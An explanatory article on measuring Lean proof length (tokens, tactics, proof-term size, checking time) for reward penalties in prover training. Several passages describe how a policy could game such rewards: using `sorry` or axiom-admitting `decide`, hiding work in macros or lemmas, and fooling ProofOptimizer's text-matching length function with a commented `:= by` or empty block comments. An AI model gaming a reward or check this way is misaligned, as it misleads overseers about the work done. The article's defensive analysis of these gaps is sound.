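# Proof length in Lean: source text, proof-term size and checking cost as targets for reward penalties

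## How a proof gets from text to a checked theorem

Lean is a programming language and interactive theorem prover in which people state mathematical claims and write proofs that a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians use it to formalize research, and engineers use it to prove that software meets a specification. Its main mathematics library, Mathlib, contains roughly 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, according to the lecture notes *Advanced Lean*. Language models now write Lean proofs too, and researchers train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether Lean accepts the proof.

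A person or a model writes a Lean proof as text, Lean expands the text into a far more explicit object, and then Lean checks that object. A one-word text can expand into a very large object or take a long time to check, so the length of a proof can mean several things. Anyone who wants a model to produce proofs that are short or quick to check therefore has to decide which of these to measure.

Lean uses dependent type theory, a formal language in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type of natural numbers. A proposition is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A proof that p implies q, for instance, is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking the expression's type, as compilers for ordinary programming languages routinely do.

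### A small theorem and two scripts for it

*Tactics*, a chapter of an introductory Lean textbook, opens with the theorem that if two propositions p and q both hold, then "p and q and p" holds. In the version below, `hp` and `hq` name the assumptions that p and q hold, and the comments after the dashes give the remaining goals.

```
theorem small (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro    -- two goals: p, and q ∧ p
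  exact hp           -- one goal: q ∧ p
  apply And.intro    -- two goals: q, and p
  exact hq           -- one goal: p
  exact hp           -- no goals left
```

Each of the five indented lines is a tactic, a command that transforms the current goal. A goal is a statement still to prove, together with the assumptions available for proving it. The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of a ∧ b. Lean parses p ∧ q ∧ p as p ∧ (q ∧ p), so the first `apply And.intro` replaces the original goal with two smaller ones, p and q ∧ p. `exact hp` then proves the first using the assumption `hp`, and the remaining lines prove q ∧ p in the same way. The sequence of tactics is called the proof script.

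The chapter also has a shorter script for the same theorem:

```
  apply And.intro hp
  exact And.intro hq hp
```

This one has two tactics where the other has five, and Lean builds exactly the same proof from both.

### From the script to the proof term

The *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of Lean's reference manual divides the processing of a file into parsing, macro expansion, elaboration, kernel checking and compilation. Compilation turns programs into executables and plays no part in proving a theorem. Lean parses, elaborates and checks each top-level command, such as a theorem with its proof, before going on to the next.

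Parsing turns the script's text into a syntax tree, which records, for example, that the first line is an `apply` command with `And.intro` as its argument. The parser checks only syntax, so it will accept a well-formed script that proves nothing.

Macros are abbreviations that Lean rewrites into more basic syntax when elaboration reaches them. Users can define their own, including new tactics. For example, *Advanced Lean* uses a one-line macro to create a tactic called `split_and`, which breaks an "and" into its two halves. A proof's surface length, meaning any length measured on its script, therefore depends partly on which macros exist.

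Elaboration is the stage in which Lean runs the tactics and fills in everything that the author left implicit. It produces the proof term, a single fully explicit expression. Each open goal corresponds to a hole in a partly built term: `apply And.intro` puts `And.intro` in place with two holes, and `exact hp` fills one of them. The current edition of Lean's *Tactics* shows the finished term for the small theorem as Lean prints it, the same for either script:

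```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩
```

This is a function. Given the propositions p and q and proofs of each, it returns a proof of p ∧ q ∧ p. The angle brackets are again shorthand, for two uses of `And.intro`. With nothing abbreviated the term reads:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) =>
  @And.intro p (And q p) hp (@And.intro q p hq hp)
```

Each `And.intro` now includes the two propositions it joins, which appear in neither script. So even in a toy case, the term contains more than the author typed and more than Lean prints by default.

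The growth is modest with `apply` and `exact`. Other tactics are programs that search or calculate. `simp` rewrites a goal with lemmas from a large database until no more apply, and `omega` decides statements of linear arithmetic about whole numbers. `nlinarith` looks for ways to combine inequalities, and *Advanced Lean* proves the two-variable Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with one call to it and a hint that names a single square. The user never sees the intermediate steps, but Lean still needs a complete proof term, so the tactic has to put a justification of its steps into the term or leave a calculation there for the kernel to carry out. The number of steps depends on the goal, so a call to `simp` may stand for three rewrites in one proof and thousands in another.

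The `decide` tactic is the clearest case of leaving a calculation to Lean. It proves a statement by evaluating a procedure that returns true or false. *Advanced Lean* uses it to prove in one word that 6! leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. By default, Lean runs this evaluation twice, once during elaboration and once in the kernel.

### The kernel's verdict

The kernel is the small trusted program that checks whether a proof term has the stated theorem as its type. According to the introduction to Lean's reference manual, it does nothing else. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, describes the procedure. The kernel first checks that the statement is well formed and that its name is not already in use. It then computes the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. The two don't have to match symbol for symbol, but they must be definitionally equal,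 which the kernel checks by unfolding definitions and computing.

A reader can check the small theorem by hand. The inner `And.intro` takes `hq`, a proof of q, and `hp`, a proof of p, so its type is q ∧ p. The outer one takes `hp` and that result, so its type is p ∧ (q ∧ p). This is the theorem's conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof.

The comparison uses neither the script nor the program that built the term. If a bug in a tactic produces a wrong term, the kernel rejects it, and the worst result, according to Lean's *Tactic Proofs*, is a confusing error message. Logicians call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion. Software of any complexity may search for a proof, as long as a small, separate program checks the result. The official kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself. Any program that does the kernel's job counts as a checker.

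A long or clumsy proof is therefore exactly as valid as a short one. The kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, and later proofs can use an accepted theorem in the same way however it was proved. Lean's logic even treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal (proof irrelevance). *Tactic Proofs* concludes from this that there is "no technical reason to prefer one proof term over another". The reasons for wanting short proofs lie outside the logic: people read proofs, models train on them, and computers spend time on them.

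Once the kernel has accepted a file's contents, Lean saves them to disk in an `.olean` file. The terms are stored in the same form they have in memory, so another file can import a theorem without rerunning its tactics. A separate tool, lean4checker, reads the stored terms and checks them with the kernel again. Its purpose is security, but it can also be used to measure kernel checking cost (the computation used to check the finished term) separately from elaboration cost (the computation used to run the tactics and build the term).

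### Training a model on the verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Here the model, or policy, writes proof scripts and Lean returns pass or fail. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, describes a system trained this way. Its reward was 1 if Lean accepted a proof of the statement and 0 otherwise, with a formatting penalty that encouraged the model to write lemmas before attempting the main theorem. The reward did not favour short proofs. The developers raised the maximum output length during training and left out problems that the model could already prove in more than a quarter of its attempts, so training concentrated on harder ones.

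The system fully proved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one of them with its separate geometry engine. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *ProofOptimizer* that its Lean proof of Problem 1 was 4,357 lines long and had 16 times as many characters as its informal counterpart. They argue that such length results from giving every correct proof the same reward, which does nothing to discourage redundant steps or needlessly strong automation. They add that such proofs are hard for people to understand, may make poor training data, and are slow to compile, which matters most for a shared library like Mathlib. Their explanation is plausible, but a hard problem needs a fairly long formal proof in any case, and the line count doesn't show how much of this one was unnecessary. It also doesn't show how large the proof term was or how long Lean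 took to check it.

The obvious remedy is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward of a correct proof according to some measure of its length or cost. In its simplest form the reward for a script *x* would be

R(*x*) = 1 − λ · m(*x*) if Lean accepts *x*, and R(*x*) = 0 otherwise,

where m is the chosen measure and λ sets its weight. The weight needs care. At λ = 0.001 per line, a correct proof of 4,357 lines would earn 1 − 4.357 = −3.357, and the policy would do better to submit nonsense. Gu and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the fraction by which a new proof is shorter than a given one. Their definition of the task leaves the measure open, as long as a program can compute it from the proof and always gets the same answer.

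Adding any reward penalty makes the definition of a passing proof more important. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal with a warning, and a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma still looks fully checked in the editor. A variant of `decide` has compiled code do the calculation and admits the result as an axiom, which saves the kernel work but adds to the software that one has to trust. Both are short to write and take little work to check, so a penalty on either measure would push a policy towards them. The command `#print axioms` exposes both, and Lean's guidance on validating proofs names the three standard axioms that an ordinary theorem may use. The guidance classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in isolation and confirms that the theorem proved is the one posed.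 No checker can establish that the posed theorem means what its author intended. For example, LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* points out that one can prove that a sorting function returns a list of the right length without proving that the list is in order.

A measure that covers only the main theorem misses any work moved into lemmas. The Seed-Prover paper illustrates its style with a proof that 1 + 2 = 3. In the conventional version, the theorem contains the proofs of two small facts and then a final tactic. In the lemma style, the two facts become auxiliary declarations, which are separate lemmas that hold part of the proof, leaving only the final tactic in the theorem. Such a measure would record a large saving here, although the two facts still have to be proved.

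Seed-Prover also uses length in the opposite way, to filter out lemmas whose proofs are short. In its most compute-intensive search mode, it accumulates several thousand proved facts about a problem and keeps the most promising. It discards lemmas with short proofs, presumably because facts that are so easy to prove help little with a hard problem. Since a longer proof can reflect a more substantial result as well as unnecessary steps, a length penalty should be clear about what it is meant to discourage.

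### Where one can measure

A designer can attach a penalty at five points between the script and the verdict:

- the text of the proof script, in characters, tokens, lines or tactic steps;
- the proof term, whose nodes one can count with every repetition (tree size) or with each repeated part only once (shared size);
- the work of elaboration, which Lean can limit in heartbeats, a unit based on a count of small memory allocations;
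- the work of the kernel or another checker on the finished term;
- the total time from submitting the script to receiving the verdict.

Training usually penalizes slow checking to some extent already. The Lean reference manual states that a check can in principle run forever and that, in practice, nobody can tell such a check from a very slow one. A training system therefore needs a time limit, and a correct proof that exceeds it gets the same reward as a wrong one.

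The policy controls only the text. The later items on the list also depend on the tactics, the library and the version of Lean, and the last one depends on the machine as well. In the small theorem, going from five tactics to two shortened the text but left the proof term exactly as it was. A penalty on the text would have favored the shorter version, while a penalty on the term would have treated both versions the same.

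## Measuring the text: characters, tokens, lines and tactic steps

There are several ways to count the length of a proof script, and they disagree even for a script of three lines. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, a paper on training a prover with feedback from Lean, print one that makes a good test case. The theorem is about moving the line y = −3x + 5 down by 3 units. Its assumption `h` gives the formula for y, and its conclusion is that y(x) − 3 equals −3x + 2 for every real number x. With dots in place of this statement, the text is:

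```
theorem my_favorite_theorem ... := by
  intro x
  rw [h]
  ring
```

`intro x` introduces an arbitrary real number x, `rw [h]` replaces y with its formula using the assumption `h`, and `ring` proves the remaining algebraic identity. The table gives the length of only the proof, the part after `:= by`.

| Measure | What one counts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | everything, including indentation and line breaks | 25 |
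| Characters without white space | letters, digits and symbols | 15 |
| Words | runs of characters between white space | 5 |
| Lexical tokens | names, numerals and symbols | 7 |
| Lines | lines that are not blank | 3 |
| Written tactics | commands in the script | 3 |
| Syntax-tree entries | tactic entries in Lean's analysis of the script | 4 |
| Longest branch | tactics between the original goal and the most distant finished one | 3 |

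Even a character count requires choosing whether to include indentation, which makes up 6 of the 25 characters here, and whether to count characters or bytes. A symbol such as `ℝ`, Lean's notation for the real numbers, is one character but three bytes in UTF-8.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Writing the proof on one line as `intro x; rw [h]; ring` reduces it from 3 lines to 1 and from 25 characters to 21, but increases it from 7 lexical tokens to 9 because each semicolon is a token. A policy can therefore reduce a line-count penalty just by putting more tactics on each line.

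### ProofOptimizer's length function

The lexical token count comes from ProofOptimizer, the proof-shortening model of Gu and colleagues, who publish the function in Python. It takes the full text of a theorem with its proof and works in five steps:

1. It discards the statement by keeping only what follows the first occurrence of `:= by`. If the text has no `:= by`, it keeps what follows the first `:=`.
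2. It deletes comments, first the blocks between `/-` and `-/`, then anything from `--` to the end of a line.
3. It goes through each remaining line character by character. Letters, digits, dots, underscores and primes join into one token, a space ends the token, and any other character is a token by itself.
4. It rejoins operators on a fixed list, such as `:=`, `=>` and `<;>`, which the previous step split into single characters.
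5. It adds up the tokens on all the lines. If an error occurs along the way, it returns one billion.

In the example, the first line gives `intro` and `x`, the second gives `rw`, `[`, `h` and `]`, and the third gives `ring`, for a total of 7.

Because of the third step, a name counts as one token whatever its length, so `Finset.sum_range_succ` counts the same as `h`. This is a sensible choice for Lean, since lemma names in Mathlib describe what the lemma states. A penalty on characters would reward a policy for choosing lemmas with short names and for calling every assumption by a single letter.

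The rule covers more than names. A proof in the ProofOptimizer paper contains the expression `h₀.2.1.le`, where `h₀` states that a, b and c are all positive. The expression takes the second part of `h₀`, then the first part of that, which is 0 < b, and weakens it to 0 ≤ b. It counts as one token, while the equivalent `le_of_lt (And.left (And.right h₀))` counts as 8. A numeral is also one token, however many digits it has.

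The printed code adds 1 to the total for each blank line inside the proof and each line that contains only a comment, although Gu and colleagues describe the measure as ignoring comments and line breaks. A comment on its own line between `intro x` and `rw [h]` would raise the example's count from 7 to 8, so a penalty on this count would slightly discourage comments. Dropping empty lines before counting would fix this. Lean Refactor Arena, a competition in shortening Lean proofs, strips both comments and blank lines, according to its *Contributing* page. Its early problems run from 55 to 209 lines, or 222 to 1,906 tokens.

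Lexical tokens are different from the tokens that a language model reads and writes. A model's tokenizer divides text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a name like `Finset.sum_range_succ` usually takes several tokens. The number varies from model to model, which makes it a poor basis for comparing proofs from different models. However, it determines how much compute a proof takes to generate, and output limits are set in these tokens. A model's token count may also include much more than the proof. The Leanabell model writes reasoning in ordinary language before and between its attempts, within a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and a penalty on the whole response would also penalize that reasoning.

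### How many tactics are there?

Proof length is also commonly measured by the number of tactics. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to rewrite Lean proofs for a chosen objective, as the group's earlier system, ImProver, did with general-purpose models. Its length metric is the negative of the number of tactics, so a higher score means fewer tactics.

That definition doesn't specify what counts as one tactic. Ji and colleagues use a syntax tree that records each tactic with the goal before and after it. For the example above, the tree has four entries: `intro x`, `rw [h]`, `h` and `ring`. The entry `h` is the rewrite rule inside the brackets, and it records the same change of goal as `rw [h]`. By the same logic, `rw [a, b, c]` would have four entries, although the author wrote one tactic.

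Ji and colleagues also tried a reward based on the number of tactics. They call a low count a sign of elegant reasoning, but the formula as printed adds the count to the reward, so a proof with more tactics would earn more.

The symbol `<;>` also makes the tactic count ambiguous. In `constructor <;> simp`, Lean runs `simp` on every goal that `constructor` produces. If there are two goals, the line could count as one combined command, two written tactics or three executed ones. A designer who wants to penalize the number of tactics should specify which kinds of syntax-tree nodes count, and whether to count each tactic once as written or every time Lean runs it.

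One can also count the tactics along a single path. The proof of "p and q and p" from the previous section forms a tree that branches at each `apply And.intro`. The proof has five tactics in total, but its longest branch has only three (two uses of `apply` and one `exact`).

A prover that searches for a proof one tactic at a time builds such a tree, and its developer has to choose whether to minimize the total number of steps or the length of the longest branch. The total reflects how much proof there is. The longest branch reflects how far ahead the search had to look, and adding other branches of the same length or shorter doesn't change it. For example, a split into 70 cases with one tactic each has 71 steps in total and a longest branch of 2. With `<;>`, an author can write this proof as two tactics. If the aim is to have less proof, the total is the better choice.

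### Work that escapes the count

A tactic count misses anything a policy writes as a direct term. The theorem from the previous section has the proof `⟨hp, hq, hp⟩`, which contains no tactics. A penalty on tactics would therefore favour direct terms, including long ones that nobody could read. Counting lexical tokens avoids this problem, since the term has 7 tokens, the same as the two-tactic script. Counting every node of the syntax tree, in terms as well as tactics, would also work.

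A policy that may define macros can move a script of any length into a new tactic defined above the theorem and leave one word in the proof. One fix is to count the definition as well. Another is to expand macros before counting, but only new ones, because standard tactics such as `rw` are also macros. The simplest fix is to forbid new macros. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes an Arena competition entry in which the model is instructed not to use syntax changes, metaprogramming, attributes or options. The program around the model also checks each new proof in the theorem's original context, where no new macro exists.

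Helper lemmas cause the same trouble when the measure covers only the main theorem. The instructions of Milikic and colleagues ban new lemmas outside the theorem but allow local ones inside the proof, where their tokens count. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, count the words of the whole Lean file, which includes every helper lemma and its statement. (Words have a weakness of their own: Lean accepts `rw[h]` without the space, which saves a word and changes nothing else.)

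Penalizing the length of the whole file discourages separate lemmas, because each one needs a name and a statement, and often has to repeat assumptions that were already available inside the main proof. The penalty therefore favors one long proof, even where a reusable lemma would be better for the library. Fu and colleagues make this point about length objectives in general. They also warn that rewarding the number of lemmas would encourage fake modularity, meaning lemmas that exist only to be counted.

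Automation is the hardest case, because the hidden work isn't in the text at all. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, compare two proofs of a competition problem about four natural numbers whose product is 8!. The short one is:

```
  norm_num [Nat.factorial] at h0
  have : b <= 525 := by nlinarith
  interval_cases b <;> simp_all
  <;> nlinarith
```

This proof has 20 tokens by ProofOptimizer's rules. `interval_cases b` splits it into a case for each possible value of b, and Lean then runs slow tactics on hundreds of them. The other proof works through the arithmetic explicitly in more than 130 lines, yet it compiles over 20 times faster. The work inside a tactic can also make the proof term far larger than one would expect from the script (see the next section).

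Counting the lemmas named in a proof doesn't solve this. Ahuja and colleagues use such a count as a separate metric, but note that `simp` and `omega` may rely on many facts not named in the proof. In one of their examples, a single rewriting command with a long list of lemmas becomes four tactics with fewer named lemmas, which improves the dependency score but worsens the tactic count.

A penalty could instead give each tactic a fixed weight. Ji and colleagues assign every tactic a fixed power value, though they do so to reward strong automation. A fixed weight would be a rough guide to checking time at best, since the same tactic can be almost instant on one goal and very slow on another. Milikic and colleagues explicitly instruct the model not to assume that a tactic always takes the same amount of computation.

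The effective repair is to measure the computation separately and add it to the objective. The Arena's score, as Milikic and colleagues report it, is

S = (L + H + C) / 3, with L = 100(1 − t/t_ref), H = 100(1 − h/h_ref) and C = 100k/m.

Here t and h are the new proof's token count and heartbeats, t_ref and h_ref are the reference values for the original proof, and k is how many of the m required Lean versions accept the new proof. A rewrite that halves the tokens raises L by 50 points. If it also uses 50% more heartbeats than the original, H falls by 50 points and the rewrite gains nothing.

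### What follows from splitting at the first `:= by`

ProofOptimizer's function has gaps because it uses simple text matching. The following analysis is based on the published code, not on a reported exploit.

The function removes the statement before it removes comments, and it recognizes the end of the statement only by the exact string `:= by`. Lean also accepts a line break between `:=` and `by`. One can therefore write the example like this, again with dots in place of the statement:

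```
theorem my_favorite_theorem ... :=
  by
    intro x
    rw [h]
    -- := by
    ring
```

Lean treats this as the same proof as before. The function, however, finds the first `:= by` in the comment, discards everything above it and returns a length of 1. It would still return 1 if a thousand lines replaced `intro x` and `rw [h]`, as long as none of them contained `:= by`.

The function treats helper lemmas that come before the theorem unevenly. If a lemma is proved by a direct term, with no `:= by` anywhere in it, the first match is in the main theorem and the whole lemma is not counted. If the lemma has an ordinary tactic proof, the first match is in the lemma, so the function counts the lemma's proof but also the statement of the main theorem, which it was supposed to leave out. This penalty would give a policy an incentive to prove its lemmas by direct terms, or just to put two spaces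 before `by`.

All of this applies only when the policy writes the text before the proof. If the training system supplies the statement up to and including `:= by` and the policy only continues from there, the first match is always in the right place.

Even then, the function can delete code along with block comments. The printed pattern matches everything from the first `/-` in the proof to the last `-/`. If a proof starts and ends with an empty block comment, the function deletes the entire proof and returns 0, which earns a perfect score under a reward for relative shortening. The error can also occur unintentionally, since any proof with two block comments loses the code between them.

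Lu and colleagues publish a modified version that removes comments and then finds the end of the theorem's declaration, instead of searching for `:= by`. This closes the gap in the example above. It still discards whatever comes before the theorem, so helper lemmas have to be banned or counted separately. A more robust fix is to parse the file with Lean and count the tokens in the part it identifies as the proof. Lean's parser already has to separate statements, proofs and comments correctly, and a policy can't mislead it with spacing.

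### What text measures do well

Token counts also have advantages. Counting tokens takes almost no time and doesn't require Lean, so a training system can score a script before deciding whether to check it. The count is the same on every machine and for every version of Lean, whereas heartbeats depend on the version, so the Arena has to specify which version it uses. If a rewrite saves 12 tokens, it is also easy to see which ones were removed.

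People also read and maintain the text of a proof. Ayhon (2025) asked other users on the Lean community's chat server *What's the average length of a Lean proof?*, and they answered in lines. Mario Carneiro estimated that a hard proof in Mathlib typically takes about 10 lines and an easy one 1 line. Kenny Lau found that 71 of the 96 proofs and definitions in a file he had recently written took a single line. Another user had just finished a 1,200-line proof, which Carneiro called a ridiculous size that would make Lean slow to respond. Niels Voss argued for keeping proofs short because somebody may have to rewrite a proof from scratch when a change to Mathlib breaks it.

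The same users did not treat length as the goal. Lau called the number of lines an indicator, and he would rather have 100 lemmas with short proofs than one lemma with a 100-line proof. Winston Yin thought the real aims were readability and reuse, and that short proofs go together with these only to some extent. He found that too many small lemmas made the main argument harder to follow.

Fu and colleagues compared their refactoring system, which does not aim for short proofs, with a general coding agent, and had a language model grade the results for structure, readability and similar qualities. On 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, the coding agent removed more words (8.3% against 4.5%), but the refactoring system got the higher average grade (4.27 against 3.96). On 96 proofs from PutnamBench, a collection of older problems from the same competition, the refactoring system both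 removed more words and got the higher average grade. The grades are only a rough guide to human opinion, since the model and human reviewers preferred the same version in 75% of a sample of 28 problems. Still, the Putnam 2025 result fits the Lean users' view that the version with fewer words does not always read better.

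## How a short script becomes a large proof term

Most of the growth from a short script to a large proof term comes from arguments that the author left out, proofs that a rewrite is valid inside a larger expression, certificates from arithmetic procedures, and case splits.

### Arguments that the author leaves out

Lean adds the arguments that an author leaves out (implicit arguments), as it did with the propositions in `And.intro`. Arithmetic needs more of them. For a natural number a, the expression `a + 2` becomes:

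```
@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) a
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2))
```

The first three `Nat`s are the types of the two inputs and the result. The parentheses after them contain a type-class instance. Type classes let many types share a notation such as `+`, and an instance supplies the operation for one type. In an abstract commutative ring, Lean finds the addition through a chain of weaker algebraic structures, and the term contains the whole chain at every plus sign.

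*Proof size* (Massot, 2019) gives an example from Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. A two-line proof that a · 1 = a for rational numbers has 111 characters. The proof term Lean builds from it has 7,751 characters in full and 2,015 in Lean's usual display, which hides implicit arguments.

In a far more extreme case, Selsam (2020) found a type-class goal in Mathlib that would take about 1 GB to print. He suspected that the goal was mostly repetition and would be small if each distinct subterm were stored only once, since Lean solved it in only 5 milliseconds.

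### Rewriting inside a larger expression

Suppose `h` states that a = b, and the goal is 4 · (37 + a) = 4 · (37 + b), an example from the Lean community's *How to use congr()*. On paper, one replaces a with b and is done. In Lean, the term has to show that the replacement is valid at that place in the expression. The lemma `congrArg` does this for one layer at a time: if x = y, then f(x) = f(y) for any function f. The example needs it twice, once for adding 37 and once for multiplying by 4:

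```
@congrArg Nat Nat (37 + a) (37 + b) (fun x => 4 * x)
  (@congrArg Nat Nat a b (fun x => 37 + x) h)
```

Each use of `congrArg` also includes the expressions before and after the change. If the rewritten part is d layers deep, the proof uses `congrArg` d times, and the expressions get longer with each layer outward. Their combined length is roughly proportional to 1 + 2 + … + d, or about d²/2, if one counts every repetition.

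The `simp` tactic builds these proofs automatically. When it makes several rewrites in a row, it also has to join their proofs. It combines a proof of A = B with a proof of B = C to get a proof of A = C, and the joining step includes all three expressions. Lean's developer documentation page *Simplifying Application Arguments and Congruence Lemma Application* recommends never computing the type of such a proof during simplification, because the proof can be arbitrarily complex.

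Some rewrites add almost nothing to the proof term. According to Lean's documentation of `simp`, a simplification result may come without a proof, in which case Lean treats the two sides as equal by definition. The kernel then confirms this by computing.

### Certificates from arithmetic procedures

`linarith` proves linear inequalities by finding a suitable combination of the assumptions. Suppose x ≤ 2y and y ≤ 3, and the goal is x ≤ 6. The tactic assumes the opposite, x > 6, and looks for multipliers that lead to a contradiction. Here 1, 2 and 1 work:

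1 · (x − 2y) + 2 · (y − 3) + 1 · (6 − x) = 0

The first two brackets are at most 0 and the third is less than 0, so the sum must be less than 0. But the sum equals 0, which is a contradiction. The three multipliers are the certificate. The term has to contain the proof built from them, including the multiplied inequalities, their sum, and the algebra showing that everything cancels.

Equations have a similar kind of certificate. For example, x² = y² follows from x = y because x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), and x − y is 0 by assumption. The multiplier here is the polynomial x + y. Lean's documentation of `grind`, a tactic that combines several automated reasoning methods, calls this a Nullstellensatz certificate. A certificate that uses several assumptions has one polynomial multiplier for each, and these polynomials can be long.

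The `ring` tactic proves algebraic identities by converting both sides to a standard form. According to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019), an overview of Mathlib in the Lean 3 era, the tactic produces a proof term that traces every step of the conversion. An identity that a person would accept at a glance can therefore have a large proof term.

*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) measured the effect in current Lean by comparing different proofs of the same theorems. Its node counts leave out implicit arguments and instances, so the complete terms are larger.

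| Theorem | Proof | Tokens in the script | Nodes in the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss's formula for 1 + 2 + … + n | induction, finished by `ring` | 32 | 862 |
| Gauss's formula | induction, with each rewrite written out | 72 | 201 |
| √2 is irrational | parity argument in one proof | 164 | 6,385 |
| √2 is irrational | same argument, split into two lemmas | 215 | 154 |
| √2 is irrational | same argument in smaller steps | 358 | 1,222 |

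In the proofs of Gauss's formula, replacing `ring` with individual rewrites more than doubles the length of the script but shrinks the proof term by about three quarters. A penalty on script length would favor the `ring` proof, while a penalty on term size would favor the one with individual rewrites.

The count drops from 6,385 nodes to 154 mostly because the second version keeps its `nlinarith` certificates in auxiliary declarations, which the count leaves out. Such certificates make up most of the first term. Once Nikolaou expands the auxiliary declarations and simplifies the resulting terms, the two proofs have 12,836 and 9,673 nodes.

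Lean also creates auxiliary declarations automatically. Since version 4.19, `omega` always puts its proof into one. According to Lean's release notes (2025), this reduced the compiled file of one library module from 20 MB to 5 MB, and the whole compiled standard library by 5%. This is probably because expressions can contain proofs, such as a proof that an index is within the bounds of a vector. If such an expression occurs many times, Lean can now repeat a short name instead of the whole proof. A policy's score under a term-size penalty could therefore change with a new version of Lean, even if its scripts stayed the same.

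In Lean's *Test "perf/grind-ring-5"*, the exported file for a single theorem proved with `grind` has about 203,100 lines and takes up 9.9 MB. Such exports normally include the definitions and lemmas that a proof depends on, so the proof term accounts for only part of the file.

### Case splits

Suppose an assumption states that the natural number n is less than 10, and the goal is n² < 10,000. A script of four tokens can prove this by checking every value:

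```
interval_cases n <;> norm_num
```

This creates ten goals, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic in each. The proof term contains a separate proof for every case. If the bound in the assumption changes from 10 to 100, the same script still works but produces 100 cases. With two variables, the numbers of cases multiply.

### Three shortened proofs

Gu and colleagues print several proofs with their running times before and after shortening. Three of them show how differently a shorter script can turn out:

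| Problem | Original | Shortened | How the shortened proof works |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aime_1984_p1` | 0.91 s | 10.84 s | writes out two long sums |
| `mathd_numbertheory_711` | 4.87 s | 74.63 s | checks every pair of values |
| `mathd_numbertheory_765` | 2.50 s | 0.50 s | uses `omega` instead of a case split |

The first problem is about a sequence in which each value is 1 more than the one before. Given that u(1) + u(2) + … + u(98) = 137, one has to show that u(2) + u(4) + … + u(98) = 93. The shortened proof is:

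```
  simp_all [Finset.sum_range_succ]
  linarith
```

ProofOptimizer's function counts this script as 5 tokens: `simp_all`, the two square brackets, the lemma name and `linarith`. The lemma splits the last term off a sum, and `simp_all` applies it repeatedly until it has written out both sums, one with 98 terms and the other with 49.

`simp_all` must also have reduced the values of u to a common starting point, u(0), because `linarith` needs facts about particular numbers and can't use a rule about every n. Going from u(98) to u(0) takes 98 steps. If `simp_all` did this separately for every term, it would need 1 + 2 + … + 98 = 4,851 steps for the first sum and 2 + 4 + … + 98 = 2,450 for the second, or 7,301 in total. If it reused every earlier result, 98 would be enough. The script doesn't show how close it came to either number.

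The original proof avoids this repetition by showing once, for all n, that u(n) = u(0) + n. The first sum is then 98 · u(0) + 4,851 = 137, which gives 49 · u(0) = −2,357. The second sum is 49 · u(0) + 2,450 = 93. The proof takes dozens of lines in Lean but runs almost 12 times faster.

The goal in `mathd_numbertheory_711` is to prove that m + n is at least 72 when m and n are positive integers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112. Both proofs first derive m · n = 896. They then assume that m + n is less than 72, which means m and n are at most 71, and look for a contradiction by checking cases.

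The original proof splits on m first and runs `omega` on each of the 71 cases. Once m is a specific number, m · n = 896 is a linear equation in n, so `omega` can decide whether it has a solution with m + n below 72. This closes every case except m = 28 (with n = 32) and m = 32 (with n = 28), and the proof then splits on n in those two cases. That makes at most 71 + 2 · 71 = 213 goals. The shortened proof leaves out the `omega` call and splits on both variables, which gives about 71 · 71 = 5,041 cases.

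The early call, written `(try omega) <;>`, is 5 tokens long. Gu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to its removal, and the roughly 24-fold increase in the number of goals is consistent with that explanation. But the two scripts also differ in other ways. Putting the call back into the short version and timing it again would test the explanation directly.

`mathd_numbertheory_765` had the opposite result. Here x is a negative integer, 24x leaves remainder 15 when divided by 1199, and the goal is to prove that x ≤ −449. The original proof checks all 448 values from −448 to −1. The shortened proof is a single call to `omega`, which replaces these checks with a few steps of algebra. It can treat the condition as an equation, 24x = 1199q + 15 for some integer q. The solutions are x = −449 + 1199k for integers k, so a value between −448 and −1 would require 1 ≤ 1199k ≤ 448, which no integer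 k satisfies.

None of these examples includes a term size. Gu and colleagues blame large proof terms for the slowdown in `aime_1984_p1`, but they timed whole Lean runs, excluding import loading, so their times cover both running the tactics and checking the term. The listings therefore show that a shorter script can be much slower or much faster, but not how large the terms were or whether the time went into building them, checking them or searching for a proof.

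### Search effort and the recorded proof

A tactic can do a lot of work that doesn't appear in the proof term. The command `first | linarith | nlinarith | omega` tries the three tactics in order until one succeeds, and only the successful one contributes to the term. If `nlinarith` spends ten seconds failing before `omega` succeeds, the term is the same as if the script had used `omega` alone. In a discussion that began with Mr Proof (2024), *Lean 4 needs to be optimised by at least 10x. Ideas?*, Henrik Böving pointed out that finished terms no longer refer to the tactics that built them, and that a tactic may produce a term that looks very simple.

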